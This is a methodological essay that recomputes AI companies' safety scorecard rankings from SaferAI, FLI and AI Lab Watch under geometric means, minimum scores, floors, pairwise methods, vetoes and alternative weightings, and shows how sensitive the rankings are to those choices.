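In SaferAI's table, xAI scores 5% for risk treatment and 22% for risk identification. If the domains were combined using an equally weighted geometric mean, xAI would need to gain 22 / 4 = 5.5 points in identification to offset losing one point in treatment. With an equally weighted arithmetic mean, it would need to gain only one.

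The next table shows composites recalculated from the domain scores that Stelling and colleagues published. The last column is for a third rule, under which a company's composite is its lowest domain score.

| Company | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34.25 | 32.4 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 33.25 | 33.0 | 28 |
| G42 | 24.25 | 23.0 | 17 |
| Meta | 21.25 | 20.8 | 15 |
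| Google DeepMind | 20.50 | 19.7 | 12 |
| Microsoft | 18.25 | 15.9 | 7 |
| Amazon | 17.75 | 17.1 | 11 |
| xAI | 16.00 | 13.9 | 5 |
| NVIDIA | 15.50 | 14.9 | 11 |
| Magic | 11.00 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Naver | 10.00 | 9.2 | 7 |
| Cohere | 7.75 | 7.4 | 5 |

The geometric mean reverses the order at the top:

- Anthropic: (26 × 21 × 41 × 49)^(1/4) = 1,096,914^(1/4) = 32.4
- OpenAI: (32 × 28 × 38 × 35)^(1/4) = 1,191,680^(1/4) = 33.0

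Anthropic has a higher average than OpenAI, but its scores are less even, ranging from 21% to 49%, while OpenAI's range from 28% to 38%. The domain scores are rounded to whole percentages, but rounding could explain why OpenAI passes Anthropic only if it had favoured OpenAI in most of the eight scores. Amazon also passes Microsoft, and NVIDIA passes xAI, but these two reversals matter less because SaferAI published the same rounded total for both companies in each pair.

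Under the geometric mean, a company raises its composite score most by improving its weakest domain. Ten more points for risk treatment would raise xAI's composite by 4.4 points, while ten more for risk identification would raise it by 1.4. Under an arithmetic mean, either improvement would add 2.5 points.

The result also depends on whether a scorecard multiplies only its domain scores or the indicators within them too. The recalculation above multiplies the domain scores but keeps SaferAI's averages within each domain. Seven of the twelve companies score 0% on the internal audit indicator, so multiplying the indicators as well would give at least those seven an overall score of zero.

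### What to do with a zero

xAI's July 2025 scores from FLI have the same problem. Its zero for risk assessment makes its geometric mean zero, whatever it scores elsewhere. DeepSeek and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI) also had zeros, so the three companies would tie for last place, although their averages were 1.23, 0.37 and 0.62.

One fix is to replace the zero with a small positive number. Meta's geometric mean is 0.94. xAI's depends on the replacement:

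| Value used instead of 0 | xAI's geometric mean |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 1.07 |

xAI's other five scores multiply to 2.202 and all six of Meta's to 0.694, so xAI takes the lead once the replacement exceeds 0.694 / 2.202 = 0.32. The figure of 0.7 is the value of a D-, the lowest passing grade, and 0.01 is simply a small number. It is hard to see why either would be the right one.

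Another fix is to add the same amount to every score before multiplying. Adding 0.1 leaves Meta ahead of xAI, but adding 1 puts xAI ahead. Adding 1 amounts to a scale where an F is worth 1 and an A is worth 5, which would be no less reasonable than FLI's.

Both fixes are arbitrary because FLI's zero is a convention. An F doesn't mean a company has no safety practices. SaferAI's zero has a clearer meaning, but a company that says nothing about one topic may still have done something about that topic or others.

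An advantage of the geometric mean over the average is that changing a domain's units doesn't change the ranking. If FLI multiplied all its information sharing scores by 25, every company's geometric mean would rise by the same factor. However, moving the zero point of a domain's scale can change the ranking.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations faced the same choice with its Human Development Index, which until 2010 was an arithmetic mean of separate scores for life expectancy, education and income. In its 2010 report, the UN switched to a geometric mean so that a country could no longer fully offset poor health with high income.

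The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, worked out the trade-offs that the new formula implied and found them troubling. The index measures life expectancy from a minimum of 20 years and uses the logarithm of income relative to a minimum income. For small changes, the extra annual income per person that makes up for one year of life expectancy is

income × ln(income / minimum income) / (life expectancy − 20)

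In the 2010 Human Development Index, the minimum income was $163. Zimbabwe had an income of $176 per person and a life expectancy of 47 years, which was 27 above the index's minimum. An extra year of life therefore raised its score as much as 176 × ln(176 / 163) / 27 = $0.50 of extra income per person. In the richest countries, a year was worth almost $9,000. Ravallion warned that a poor country whose health system was collapsing could still rise in the index with a little economic growth.

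The cause was Zimbabwe's income score, which was close to zero. With a geometric mean, an index rises most when its weakest part improves, so a small gain there can offset a large loss in another part. The designers wanted to stop income from offsetting poor health, but in the poorest countries they made it easier.

A scorecard that switched to multiplication could have the same problem. Google DeepMind's lowest score from SaferAI is 12% for governance. Under the geometric mean, a gain of only 12 / 26 = 0.46 points in governance would offset a one-point drop from its 27% for risk treatment. That trade-off is reasonable if governance is the company's most dangerous gap, but it follows only from governance having the lowest score.

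### Taking the lowest score

The minimum rule is stricter:

*M* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

If a company's composite score is its lowest domain score, gains in other domains can't offset that weakness. Applying this rule to SaferAI's table puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic by 28% to 21%. Both companies score lowest in risk analysis and evaluation. Compared with ranking by average, Microsoft falls from sixth to joint ninth because it scored 7% for risk identification, and xAI falls from eighth to joint last because it scored 5% for risk treatment. The top five companies stay the same, and their order changes only at the top.

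The minimum rule, which uses a company's lowest domain score as its composite, ignores most of the evidence. In the December 2025 index, every company scored lowest on existential safety, so the rule would rank companies on that domain alone and disregard the reviewers' findings on the other five. Google DeepMind (1.15) would move ahead of OpenAI (1.00). The rule also depends on scores being comparable across domains. If a panel grades existential safety more harshly than current harms, that difference can determine which score becomes the composite. A single mistaken score can also set a company's composite.

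The three rules belong to one family of formulas, called power means:

*Mₚ* = ((*x*₁ᵖ + *x*₂ᵖ + … + *x*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

A power mean with exponent *p* equals the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0, and the lowest score as *p* falls towards minus infinity. Offsetting a small loss in domain *j* takes (*x*ᵣ / *x*ⱼ)^(1 − *p*) points in domain *r* for each point lost, where *x*ᵣ and *x*ⱼ are the two domains' scores.

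A publisher can set how much offsetting to permit by choosing *p*, instead of picking one of the three named rules. On SaferAI's domain scores, Anthropic ranks above OpenAI when *p* is greater than about 0.4 and below it when *p* is smaller. None of the published scorecards includes a reason for setting *p* to 1.

### Setting a floor

A floor is a minimum score that a company must reach in a domain before the scorecard can average its domain scores as usual. A company that falls below the floor either fails outright or has its composite capped, however high its scores in other domains.

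In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) could have kept its average but capped each company's overall grade at one full letter above its grade for existential safety. A D+ in that domain would allow at most a C+ overall, a D at most a C, and an F at most a D. The table applies this cap and two stricter versions to FLI's published grades.

| Company | Existential safety | Published overall | At most one letter above existential safety | No higher than existential safety | F for existential safety fails the company |
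|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D | C | C | D | C |
| Meta | F | D+ | D | F | F |
| Z.ai | F | D- | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D- | F | F |
| xAI | F | F | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F |

The first version changes only Meta's grade, from D+ to D. It has little effect, despite sounding demanding, because the overall grades were already so low. The second version lowers six grades and makes every overall grade identical to the existential safety grade, so the overall grade adds no information. The third version raises the number of failing companies from three to six and doesn't change the grades of the top three.

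The third version is the most informative because it separates companies that have done at least some work on controlling advanced AI from those that have hardly begun. But it also means that a small change in one domain can sharply change the overall grade. Suppose five reviewers gave Meta an average of 0.60 for existential safety. If one of them changed an F to a D-, the average would rise by 0.7 / 5 = 0.14 to 0.74, which is a D-, and Meta's overall grade would jump from F to D+. Under FLI's published formula, the same change would add only 0.02 to the overall score.

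The first version has smaller jumps because the cap rises in steps with the domain grade. But the cap's level is no less arbitrary, since it could equally be set half a letter or two letters above the existential safety grade.

Floors are easier to defend when anyone can check whether a company has met them. FLI's July 2026 panel questioned most of the technical approaches to existential safety, so it would struggle to define a passing standard there. A requirement to publish a safety framework is more precise. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had none, and failing them for it would change two overall grades, Alibaba Cloud's and Z.ai's. Both companies would know how to restore their grades, but they could do so with a bad framework, so the floor would also need some standard of content.

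### Counting domains won

Condorcet's pairwise method compares two companies at a time and gives each domain's whole weight to the one that scores higher in it, however narrowly. If they tie, each gets half the weight, as Saltelli and colleagues explain.

In SaferAI's table, OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic on risk identification and on risk analysis and evaluation, but lower on risk treatment and governance. Counting domain wins with equal weights therefore produces a tie at two each. This method ignores the size of each lead, so Anthropic's 14-point lead in governance counts no more than its 3-point lead in risk treatment.

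The method gives a clearer result on the December 2025 scores from the Future of Life Institute. Meta beats xAI in three domains, loses in two and ties in one, and it has the same record against Z.ai. Meta would therefore rise from sixth place to fourth. Its score of 0.85 for information sharing, the lowest of the eight companies, had pulled down its average, but this method counts that score as only one lost domain.

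Comparing companies in pairs within each domain has advantages when the scores are letter grades, because it depends only on which of two grades is higher. Munda and Nardo favour such methods but accept that they may lose information about the size of differences. A company can win a domain with a lead of 0.01 as well as with a lead of 2.00, which is a serious problem if the narrow lead is within the margin of error.

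This method is non-compensatory only in the sense that a large lead in one domain can't offset narrow losses in several others. Wins in other domains can still outweigh a weakness in one, so the method is less strict about safety than a minimum score for each domain.

### When the winners go round in a circle

Pairwise comparisons may not produce a ranking at all. Three companies on SaferAI's table come very close to a circle:

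| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |

Meta beats Google DeepMind in three of the four domains, and Google DeepMind beats G42 in three of the four. With equal weights, G42 and Meta tie, winning two domains each. But if the first two domains have a weight of 24% each and the last two 26% each, G42 beats Meta by 52% to 48%. Meta still beats Google DeepMind and Google DeepMind still beats G42, both by 74% to 26%, so the ranking is circular.

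The usual solution is to list every possible order and choose the one with the most support. An order's support is the sum of the weights behind each pairwise result it contains. The order Meta, Google DeepMind, G42 has the most support of the six possible orders, at 0.74 + 0.48 + 0.74 = 1.96. It puts G42 last, even though G42 has the highest average of the three. Nine companies have 362,880 possible orders and twelve have about 479 million, so the calculation needs a computer.

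Under this solution, G42 would rank ahead of Meta, by 52% to 48%, if the scorecard covered only those two companies. Adding Google DeepMind puts Meta ahead of G42, even though neither company has changed.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that some such oddity is unavoidable. Take a rule that ranks three or more companies using only their order within each domain, and suppose that it meets these conditions:

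- It always produces a complete ranking without circles, whatever the orders within the domains.
- If one company is ahead of another in every domain, it is ahead in the ranking.
- The order of two companies depends only on how those two compare in each domain, not on any third company.

Arrow's theorem shows that any rule meeting all three conditions must give one domain priority over the rest. Whenever one company is ahead of another in that domain, it also ranks ahead overall, regardless of how the two compare in other domains. Scorecard designers who want several domains to matter have to give up one of the conditions.

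Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to an average, because an average uses the size of the differences between companies as well as their order. This is meaningful only if a point is worth a comparable amount in each domain. Arrow's result is therefore a weaker objection to composite scores than people sometimes think. It shows that a publisher who switches from scores to rankings must still judge how big the differences are, or else accept circular rankings or some other drawback.

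### Vetoes

Outranking methods add a veto to pairwise comparison. In the ELECTRE family, which the French mathematician Bernard Roy began developing in the 1960s, one company outranks another if the domains in its favour carry enough weight and it does not trail by too much in any domain.

Suppose SaferAI required 60% of the weight and set the veto at 20 points. Google DeepMind has 75% of the weight against G42 but trails it by 26 points on governance (12 against 38), so the veto prevents it from outranking G42. Meta still outranks Google DeepMind, since its largest deficit is 7 points. With equal weights, neither G42 nor Meta reaches 60% against the other. The ranking is therefore partial, with Meta above Google DeepMind and G42 not ranked against either.

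A partial ranking describes these three companies more accurately than a league table would, but it is less useful to a newspaper. The ranking also depends on the veto threshold. Raising the threshold from 20 to 30 points would let Google DeepMind outrank G42.

In the December 2025 index, a veto threshold of one grade point would prevent Meta from outranking xAI or Z.ai, because it trails them by 1.35 and 1.07 points on information sharing. The same threshold would have little effect on existential safety, where the widest gap was 1.22 points and most pairs of companies were much closer. Because a veto depends on differences between companies, it cannot fail all of them for low scores, as a floor can.

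### Backups and chains

The right rule depends partly on how safety practices work together. Suppose a company has two safeguards, and each one's score is the probability that it works. If the safeguards are independent backups, an accident happens only when both fail, but if both are needed to prevent an accident, one happens when either fails.

| | One safeguard at 0.9, the other at 0.1 | Both safeguards at 0.5 |
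|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Backups: at least one works | 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |
| Chain: both work | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

If the domains back each other up, a company with uneven scores is safer than one with even scores and the same average, so the average understates its safety. If the domains form a chain in which every link must hold, the uneven company is far more dangerous. Ranking companies by the probability that the chain holds gives the same order as ranking them by the geometric mean, because both increase with the product of the scores. A chain is never more reliable than its weakest link, which is the argument for looking at the minimum score.

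The example above shows only which kind of rule fits which arrangement. Actual scores are not probabilities, so multiplying them would not give a chance of survival. SaferAI's 41% for Anthropic's risk treatment, for instance, is a grade for a document.

The case for offsetting also depends on whether safeguards fail independently. Two independent backups that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time. If there is also a 5% chance of an event that disables both, the combined failure rate rises to about 6% (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01). Even if one backup otherwise never failed, the rate would still be 5%. A rushed release could be such an event, since it can cut short both internal and external tests, and a chief executive's decision could be another. FLI's July 2026 reviewers criticised OpenAI's framework for letting the leadership override its Safety Advisory Group, so several safeguards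 may depend on the same few people.

### Which safety domains are which

SaferAI's four domains look mostly like a chain. A company has to notice a risk, decide how much of it is acceptable, put safeguards in place, and have someone with the authority to act when the safeguards aren't enough. Stelling and colleagues describe the middle steps as an if-then rule, in which safeguards must reach a corresponding standard if a measurement of risk crosses a threshold. If they can't, the company should pause development or deployment. A good threshold does little if the company doesn't act when it is crossed.

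FLI's reviewers have made the same argument. In July 2025, one gave extra weight to risk treatment and governance because understanding a risk is "kind of moot" if nobody has the power to act on it. In July 2026, reviewers credited xAI with some useful risk thresholds but called them "effectively non-binding" because no procedure connected a breach to a decision about releasing the model. A weakest-link argument calls for changing the scoring rule rather than the weights, because under an average, a company still gets credit for thresholds that nobody enforces, however much weight governance has.

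On this view, the geometric mean or the minimum fits SaferAI's domains better than the average, and ranking OpenAI above Anthropic is at least as defensible as the published order. The difference is too small for either company to treat as significant. Some parts of SaferAI's domains are also less like a chain, because good safeguards can protect against a risk that the company described badly, and a government might step in where a board doesn't.

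Strong safeguards against misuse may not offset weak security. A company may train its model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the model parameters can train the refusals away. For this reason, FLI's panel criticised Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai in July 2025 for releasing their model parameters. The panel also recognised that users who run a model on their own computers get the best privacy. FLI scores both the misuse risk and the privacy benefit in its current harms domain, so a reviewer could let one offset the other. It is better to treat them separately, because they affect different people.

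Strength in one kind of testing can offset weakness in another, because internal tests, outside evaluators and rewards for reporting flaws can each catch problems that the others miss. SaferAI already treats internal and outside testing this way, and for some indicators it also lets independent audits make up for vague commitments. But a safeguard can only make up for gaps in another if it is in place when the danger arises. According to FLI's July 2026 report, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing had finished only after a period of broad use within the company. During that period, the outside testing could not have made up for gaps in the internal tests.

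Whistleblowing can reveal problems that audits and testing miss, so it can partly offset weaknesses in them. But it requires both a channel for reporting and protection from punishment, and a strong channel doesn't make up for weak protection. FLI's reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality but found that Meta had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. Averaging scores for the policy and the track record would give Meta credit for a channel that employees may be afraid to use.

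Work on current harms and work on existential safety address different harms, so mostly neither can replace the other and neither depends on the other's success. Preventing a wrongful death today doesn't stop a future system from escaping control, and failing to prevent one doesn't make work on control useless. If the purpose is to minimise total expected harm, it is reasonable to add the two scores, weighted by the size of each risk. People who think each person is owed fair treatment regardless of benefits elsewhere will want a required minimum score instead.

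A formula could reflect all this by using different rules at different levels. It could take the highest score among true backups, use a geometric mean or minimum along a chain, and add up scores for separate harms. The calculation would be harder to explain than FLI's, and the publisher would have to justify each grouping. But the current formulas also group items, and SaferAI's average of four links in a chain is probably the wrong default.

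### Duties that a company can't trade

The law generally doesn't let companies offset one duty against another. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. A company that breaks one commitment in its framework can't cancel the breach by exceeding another. In China, providers of public generative AI services must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government, and doing very well on the assessment doesn't exempt them from registering.

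The European Union's AI Act also imposes separate duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) reported that companies' practices fell short of this code and similar standards. Reviewers said companies still lacked basics such as independent oversight and measurable thresholds. A regulator could treat each gap as a separate failure, but in FLI's average they lower one or two domain grades, and Anthropic still got a C+ overall.

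FLI also scores whether companies have signed the code, as one of ten indicators for information sharing. A company that refuses can make up the points with, for example, a fuller description of how its models should behave. That may be fair, since signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to companies that don't sign.

A scorecard couldn't simply copy the legal approach, because laws usually set duties that a company can meet in full, while the scorecards describe standards that nobody has reached. The highest domain score on SaferAI's table is 49%, so a pass mark of 50% in every domain would fail all twelve companies without showing how they differ.

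Companies can also start treating legal duties as trade-offs again when the penalty is small. A company with billions in revenue may see a $1 million fine as the price of breaking a commitment. Chinese regulators can go further, with fines of up to 5% of turnover and the power to suspend a service, which then earns nothing however good the rest of the company's record is.

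## How company orderings change when the weights change

In describing their methods, neither the Future of Life Institute (FLI) nor Stelling and colleagues mention testing other weights, but readers can do so using the published scores. The results in this section are recalculated from those scores. Most keep the weighted average and change only the weights between domains.

Let *d*ᵢ be one company's lead over another in domain *i*, which is negative if it trails there, and let *w*ᵢ be the domain's weight. Its lead in the composite is

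*L* = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*d*ₙ

### Orders that no weights can reverse

If every *d*ᵢ is zero or positive and at least one is positive, the first company dominates the second. *L* then can't be negative, because weights are never negative. If even one *d*ᵢ is negative, putting all the weight on that domain puts the second company ahead.

In SaferAI's table, Anthropic dominates nine of the other eleven companies. The exceptions are OpenAI and Meta, which both beat it on risk analysis and evaluation. OpenAI also dominates nine, all except Anthropic and G42. At least one of the two dominates each of the other ten companies, so only Anthropic or OpenAI can come first, whatever the weights.

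In FLI's December 2025 index, Anthropic had the highest score in every domain, so it would rank first under any weights. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored at least as high in every domain as all five companies below them. Changing the weights could swap OpenAI and Google DeepMind or reorder the bottom five, but it couldn't move any of those five above OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

| Scorecard | Pairs of companies | Pairs that no weights can reverse |
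|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | 66 | 33 |
| FLI, December 2025 | 28 | 17 |
| FLI, July 2026 | 36 | At least 18 |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | 21 | 13 |

The July 2026 count is a minimum because it relies on letter grades. Since FLI appears to round down, a higher letter means a higher score. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have higher letters than the other six companies in every domain, so the order within those 18 pairs stays the same whatever the weights.

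Companies with the same letter grade can have different scores, so letters alone don't show whether OpenAI would rank above Google DeepMind under every weighting. In July 2026, OpenAI's letter is never below Google DeepMind's, but the two companies have the same letter for risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI led in risk assessment. In the other two domains, Google DeepMind could be ahead by almost 0.3 points. This is plausible because it was 0.33 points ahead on current harms in December.

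Anthropic and OpenAI also share a C+ for risk assessment. Because OpenAI led that domain, Anthropic no longer dominates OpenAI as it did in December.

### Letting each company choose its weights

A company that ranks low may complain that the weights don't suit it. "Benefit of the doubt" weighting addresses this complaint by giving each company the weights most favourable to it. The OECD handbook includes this method, which is a form of data envelopment analysis, a technique for comparing organisations without fixing the importance of each result in advance.

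A company's benefit-of-the-doubt score is its composite divided by the highest composite that any company gets with the same weights, using the weights that make this ratio largest. A score of 100% means that at least one set of weights puts the company first or joint first.

In SaferAI's table, Meta comes closest to the top score when all the weight is on risk analysis and evaluation. It scores 27% there and OpenAI, the leader, scores 28%, so Meta gets 96% of the top score. G42 comes closest with two thirds of the weight on risk analysis and evaluation and one third on governance. Its composite is then 24.7, which is 81% of the 30.3 that Anthropic and OpenAI both get.

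| Company | Most favourable weights | Score with those weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several, including equal weights | 100% |
| OpenAI | Several, including all on risk identification | 100% |
| Meta | All on risk analysis and evaluation | 96% |
| G42 | Two thirds on risk analysis, one third on governance | 81% |
| Google DeepMind | All on risk analysis and evaluation | 75% |
| xAI | All on risk analysis and evaluation | 75% |
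| Microsoft | All on risk treatment | 68% |
| Amazon | 30% on risk analysis, 70% on risk treatment | 60% |

The remaining four companies score between 29% (Cohere) and 51% (NVIDIA).

xAI ties with Google DeepMind here, although it scored only 5% for risk treatment, because its preferred weights ignore that domain. This is the main weakness of the method. A company can hide a dangerous gap by giving it no weight, and each company is judged by a different standard. Publishers can limit the problem by requiring a minimum weight for every domain, but they then have to choose the minimum.

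Saisana, Saltelli and colleagues (2006) note that data envelopment analysis avoids subjective weights, and that its results don't depend on how the publisher first puts the indicators on a common scale. But they add that other subjective decisions still make the results uncertain.

The method is more useful for showing that a company is behind. In December 2025, Anthropic led every FLI domain, so each other company did best when all the weight went to the domain where it came closest to Anthropic. With those weights, OpenAI gets 96% of Anthropic's score and Google DeepMind gets 94%. The other five companies get at most 69%, which is DeepSeek's result for current harms (1.67 / 2.43).

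### Break-even weights

A company that dominates another ranks at least as high under every possible weighting, even absurd ones. For pairs of companies whose order depends on the weights, it helps to know how large a change would reverse it. The simplest test changes one domain's weight and splits the remaining weight equally among the others.

Suppose company A leads company B by *L* under equal weights, and B leads A by *g* in one of *n* domains. A's leads in the other domains add up to *nL* + *g*, so they average (*nL* + *g*) / (*n* − 1). The two composites are equal when

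*w* × *g* = (1 − *w*) × (*nL* + *g*) / (*n* − 1)

Solving for *w* gives the break-even weight:

*w* = (*L* + *g*/*n*) / (*L* + *g*)

If A leads in the domain, *g* is negative, and B may pass A when the weight falls instead of rising. If the result is below 0% or above 100%, no weight on that domain changes the order.

Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point on SaferAI's table and by 14 points in governance. The break-even weight for governance is therefore

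(1 − 14/4) / (1 − 14) = −2.5 / −13 = 19.2%

SaferAI gives governance a weight of 25%. Lowering it to 18% would move OpenAI ahead of Anthropic into first place, as would raising the weight on risk analysis above 34% or on risk identification above 36%. Changing the weight on risk treatment alone would not put OpenAI first, because Anthropic leads by a third of a point even when that weight is zero.

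Meta leads Google DeepMind by 0.75 points overall, but Google DeepMind is 7 points ahead on risk treatment. The two would tie if risk treatment had a weight of (0.75 + 7/4) / (0.75 + 7) = 32%. G42's third place also depends on its 23-point lead over Meta in governance. If governance counted for less than 14%, Meta would pass G42.

These thresholds can help readers who have a rough idea of how much each domain should count but no exact weights in mind. On these scores, Google DeepMind ranks above Meta if safeguards get a third or more of the total weight, but not if they get a quarter.

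The same formula applies to FLI's July 2025 index, where xAI led Meta by 0.175 points overall but trailed it by one point on risk assessment, which covers testing models for dangerous capabilities. The break-even weight for risk assessment is (0.175 + 1/6) / 1.175 = 29%. Raising the weight to 30% would put Meta ahead, without a floor or a different formula for combining the scores.

#### Weights that start out unequal

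Stein-Perlman's weights for AI Lab Watch ranged from 6% to 27%, so a fairer test changes one weight at a time and keeps the others in their original proportions. Google DeepMind would then pass Anthropic if the weight on planning rose from 6% to more than 39%, or if the weight on scheming risk prevention rose from 21% to more than 65%. OpenAI would pass Google DeepMind if the weight on sharing information about risks rose from 8% to more than 23%.

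Replacing all of Stein-Perlman's weights with equal ones changes surprisingly little:

| Company | Published | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 27% | 179 / 7 = 25.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 141 / 7 = 20.1% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 108 / 7 = 15.4% |
| Meta | 5% | 31 / 7 = 4.4% |
| xAI | 3% | 31 / 7 = 4.4% |
| Microsoft | 3% | 19 / 7 = 2.7% |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 10 / 7 = 1.4% |

The only change in the order is that Meta and xAI tie. Their scores are identical except that Meta has 28% for safety research and 0% for information sharing, while xAI has the reverse. The company that scored in the more heavily weighted of those two domains therefore ranks higher. Stein-Perlman gave safety research a weight of 14% and information sharing 8%, so moving three percentage points from research to information sharing would have produced a tie.

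### Changing the weight on current harms or existential safety

People disagree most about how much weight to give existential safety and current harms. With the other five domains weighted equally, the December 2025 order stays the same for any weight on existential safety from zero to 67%. Above 67%, Google DeepMind passes OpenAI. The weight on current harms affects the order much more, but only among the bottom five companies. The table shows their composite scores at different weights on current harms.

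| Weight on current harms | xAI | Z.ai | Meta | DeepSeek | Alibaba Cloud | Highest of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.30 | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.89 | 0.89 | xAI |
| 16.7% (published) | 1.17 | 1.12 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.98 | xAI |
| 25% | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.08 | 1.02 | Meta |
| 30% | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.12 | 1.05 | Meta |
| 35% | 1.04 | 1.09 | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.08 | DeepSeek |
| 40% | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.20 | 1.10 | DeepSeek |

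For example, xAI averaged 1.296 on the other five domains and scored 0.57 on current harms. With a 35% weight on current harms, its composite is 0.65 × 1.296 + 0.35 × 0.57 = 1.04.

xAI goes from first of the five to last as the weight roughly doubles, and DeepSeek goes from fourth to first. The first change comes at 21%, when Meta passes Z.ai. Someone who wanted current harms to count for a quarter of the grade, which is hardly extreme, would have ranked Meta fourth overall instead of sixth.

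Among the top three, current harms would need more than 51% of the weight to put Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI.

#### What the July 2026 letters allow

The July 2026 index is harder to test. Dropping current harms and averaging the point values of the remaining letter grades gives xAI 0.54, Alibaba Cloud 0.48 and Z.ai 0.34, which would move xAI from seventh to fifth. But this calculation counts every F as zero, and those three companies have eight Fs between them.

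The published totals allow a better calculation. Z.ai's overall score of 0.88 means that its six domain scores add up to about 5.28. Its C- for current harms is worth at least 1.7 and less than 2.0. The other five domains must therefore average between (5.28 − 2.0) / 5 = 0.66 and (5.28 − 1.7) / 5 = 0.72. The same steps give these ranges without current harms:

| Company | Published overall | Score for current harms | Average of the other five domains |
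|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 1.7 to 2.0 | 0.66 to 0.72 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 1.7 to 2.0 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0 to 0.7 | 0.64 to 0.78 |

The ranges overlap, so the published figures don't show whether xAI would pass the other two. It would if its score for current harms were close to zero, but probably not if that score were near the 0.57 it got in December.

Raising the weight on current harms gives a clearer result. Meta's overall score is 0.44 points higher than Z.ai's, but Z.ai leads on current harms by between 0.7 and 1.3 points. By the break-even formula, Z.ai would pass Meta when current harms have a weight somewhere between 38% and 49%. Alibaba Cloud's range is almost the same. These ranges are consistent with the break-even weights from the letter grades alone, which are 39% for Alibaba Cloud and 44% for Z.ai.

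Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38 points overall. OpenAI leads on risk assessment, but by less than 0.4 points, because both companies have a C+ there. By the formula, OpenAI could come first only if risk assessment had more than (0.38 + 0.4/6) / 0.78 = 57% of the weight, and the threshold is higher if OpenAI's lead is smaller. For Google DeepMind to pass OpenAI, either current harms or information sharing would need at least 56% of the weight.

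### Counting all possible weightings

Break-even weights change one domain at a time. Another approach considers every possible set of weights and asks what share of them puts a given company ahead. If all sets are equally likely, an exact formula gives the answer:

*P* = the sum, over every domain where *d*ᵢ > 0, of *d*ᵢⁿ⁻¹ / ∏(*d*ᵢ − *d*ⱼ)

The product covers every other domain *j*. The formula works only if the positive leads all differ. If two are equal, one can calculate the other company's share and subtract it from 1, provided that company's leads all differ.

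With two domains, the result is easy to check. If a company leads by 3 points in one domain and trails by 1 in the other, the formula gives 3 / (3 + 1) = 75%. This is correct because the company is ahead whenever the first domain has more than a quarter of the weight.

On SaferAI's table, Anthropic's leads over OpenAI are −6, −7, 3 and 14. The two positive leads contribute

- 3³ / [(3 + 6)(3 + 7)(3 − 14)] = 27 / −990 = −0.027
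- 14³ / [(14 + 6)(14 + 7)(14 − 3)] = 2,744 / 4,620 = 0.594

Their sum is 0.567, so Anthropic leads under about 57% of all weightings. Google DeepMind leads Meta in only one domain, by 7 points, which puts it ahead overall under 343 / (8 × 13 × 10) = 33% of weightings. Meta leads under the other 67%.

| Scorecard | Comparison | Share of weightings |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | Anthropic above OpenAI | 57% |
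| SaferAI | G42 above Meta | 66% |
| SaferAI | Meta above Google DeepMind | 67% |
| SaferAI | Microsoft above Amazon | 59% |
| SaferAI | xAI above NVIDIA | 54% |
| FLI, December 2025 | OpenAI above Google DeepMind | 94% |
| FLI, December 2025 | xAI above Z.ai | 66% |
| FLI, December 2025 | xAI above Meta | 58% |
| FLI, December 2025 | Z.ai above Meta | 50% |
| AI Lab Watch | Anthropic above Google DeepMind | 91% |
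| AI Lab Watch | Google DeepMind above OpenAI | 84% |

FLI published Z.ai fifth and Meta sixth in December, but half of all weightings put them the other way round.

These percentages are less objective than they look, because treating all weightings as equally likely gives extreme ones a lot of influence. In a scorecard with four domains, half of all possible weightings give a single domain more than half the total weight, and only 22% (0.6³) give every domain at least 10%. Within that more moderate group, Anthropic leads OpenAI under 63% of weightings and Meta leads Google DeepMind under 74%.

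The result also depends on how the publisher divides the domains. If SaferAI split governance into two domains, such as decision-making and oversight, and each company kept its current governance score in both, the share of random weightings that put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI would rise from 57% to 82%. This is because the two domains would together receive two fifths of the total weight on average, instead of the quarter that governance receives now.

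The share of weightings that put one company ahead of another also doesn't measure the size of the lead. In December, DeepSeek was ahead of Alibaba Cloud under 77% of weightings, although their published scores differed by only 0.04 points. The 57% figure is the share of weightings that put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, not the probability that Anthropic is safer or has a better framework. Nobody has proposed most of the weightings in the set.

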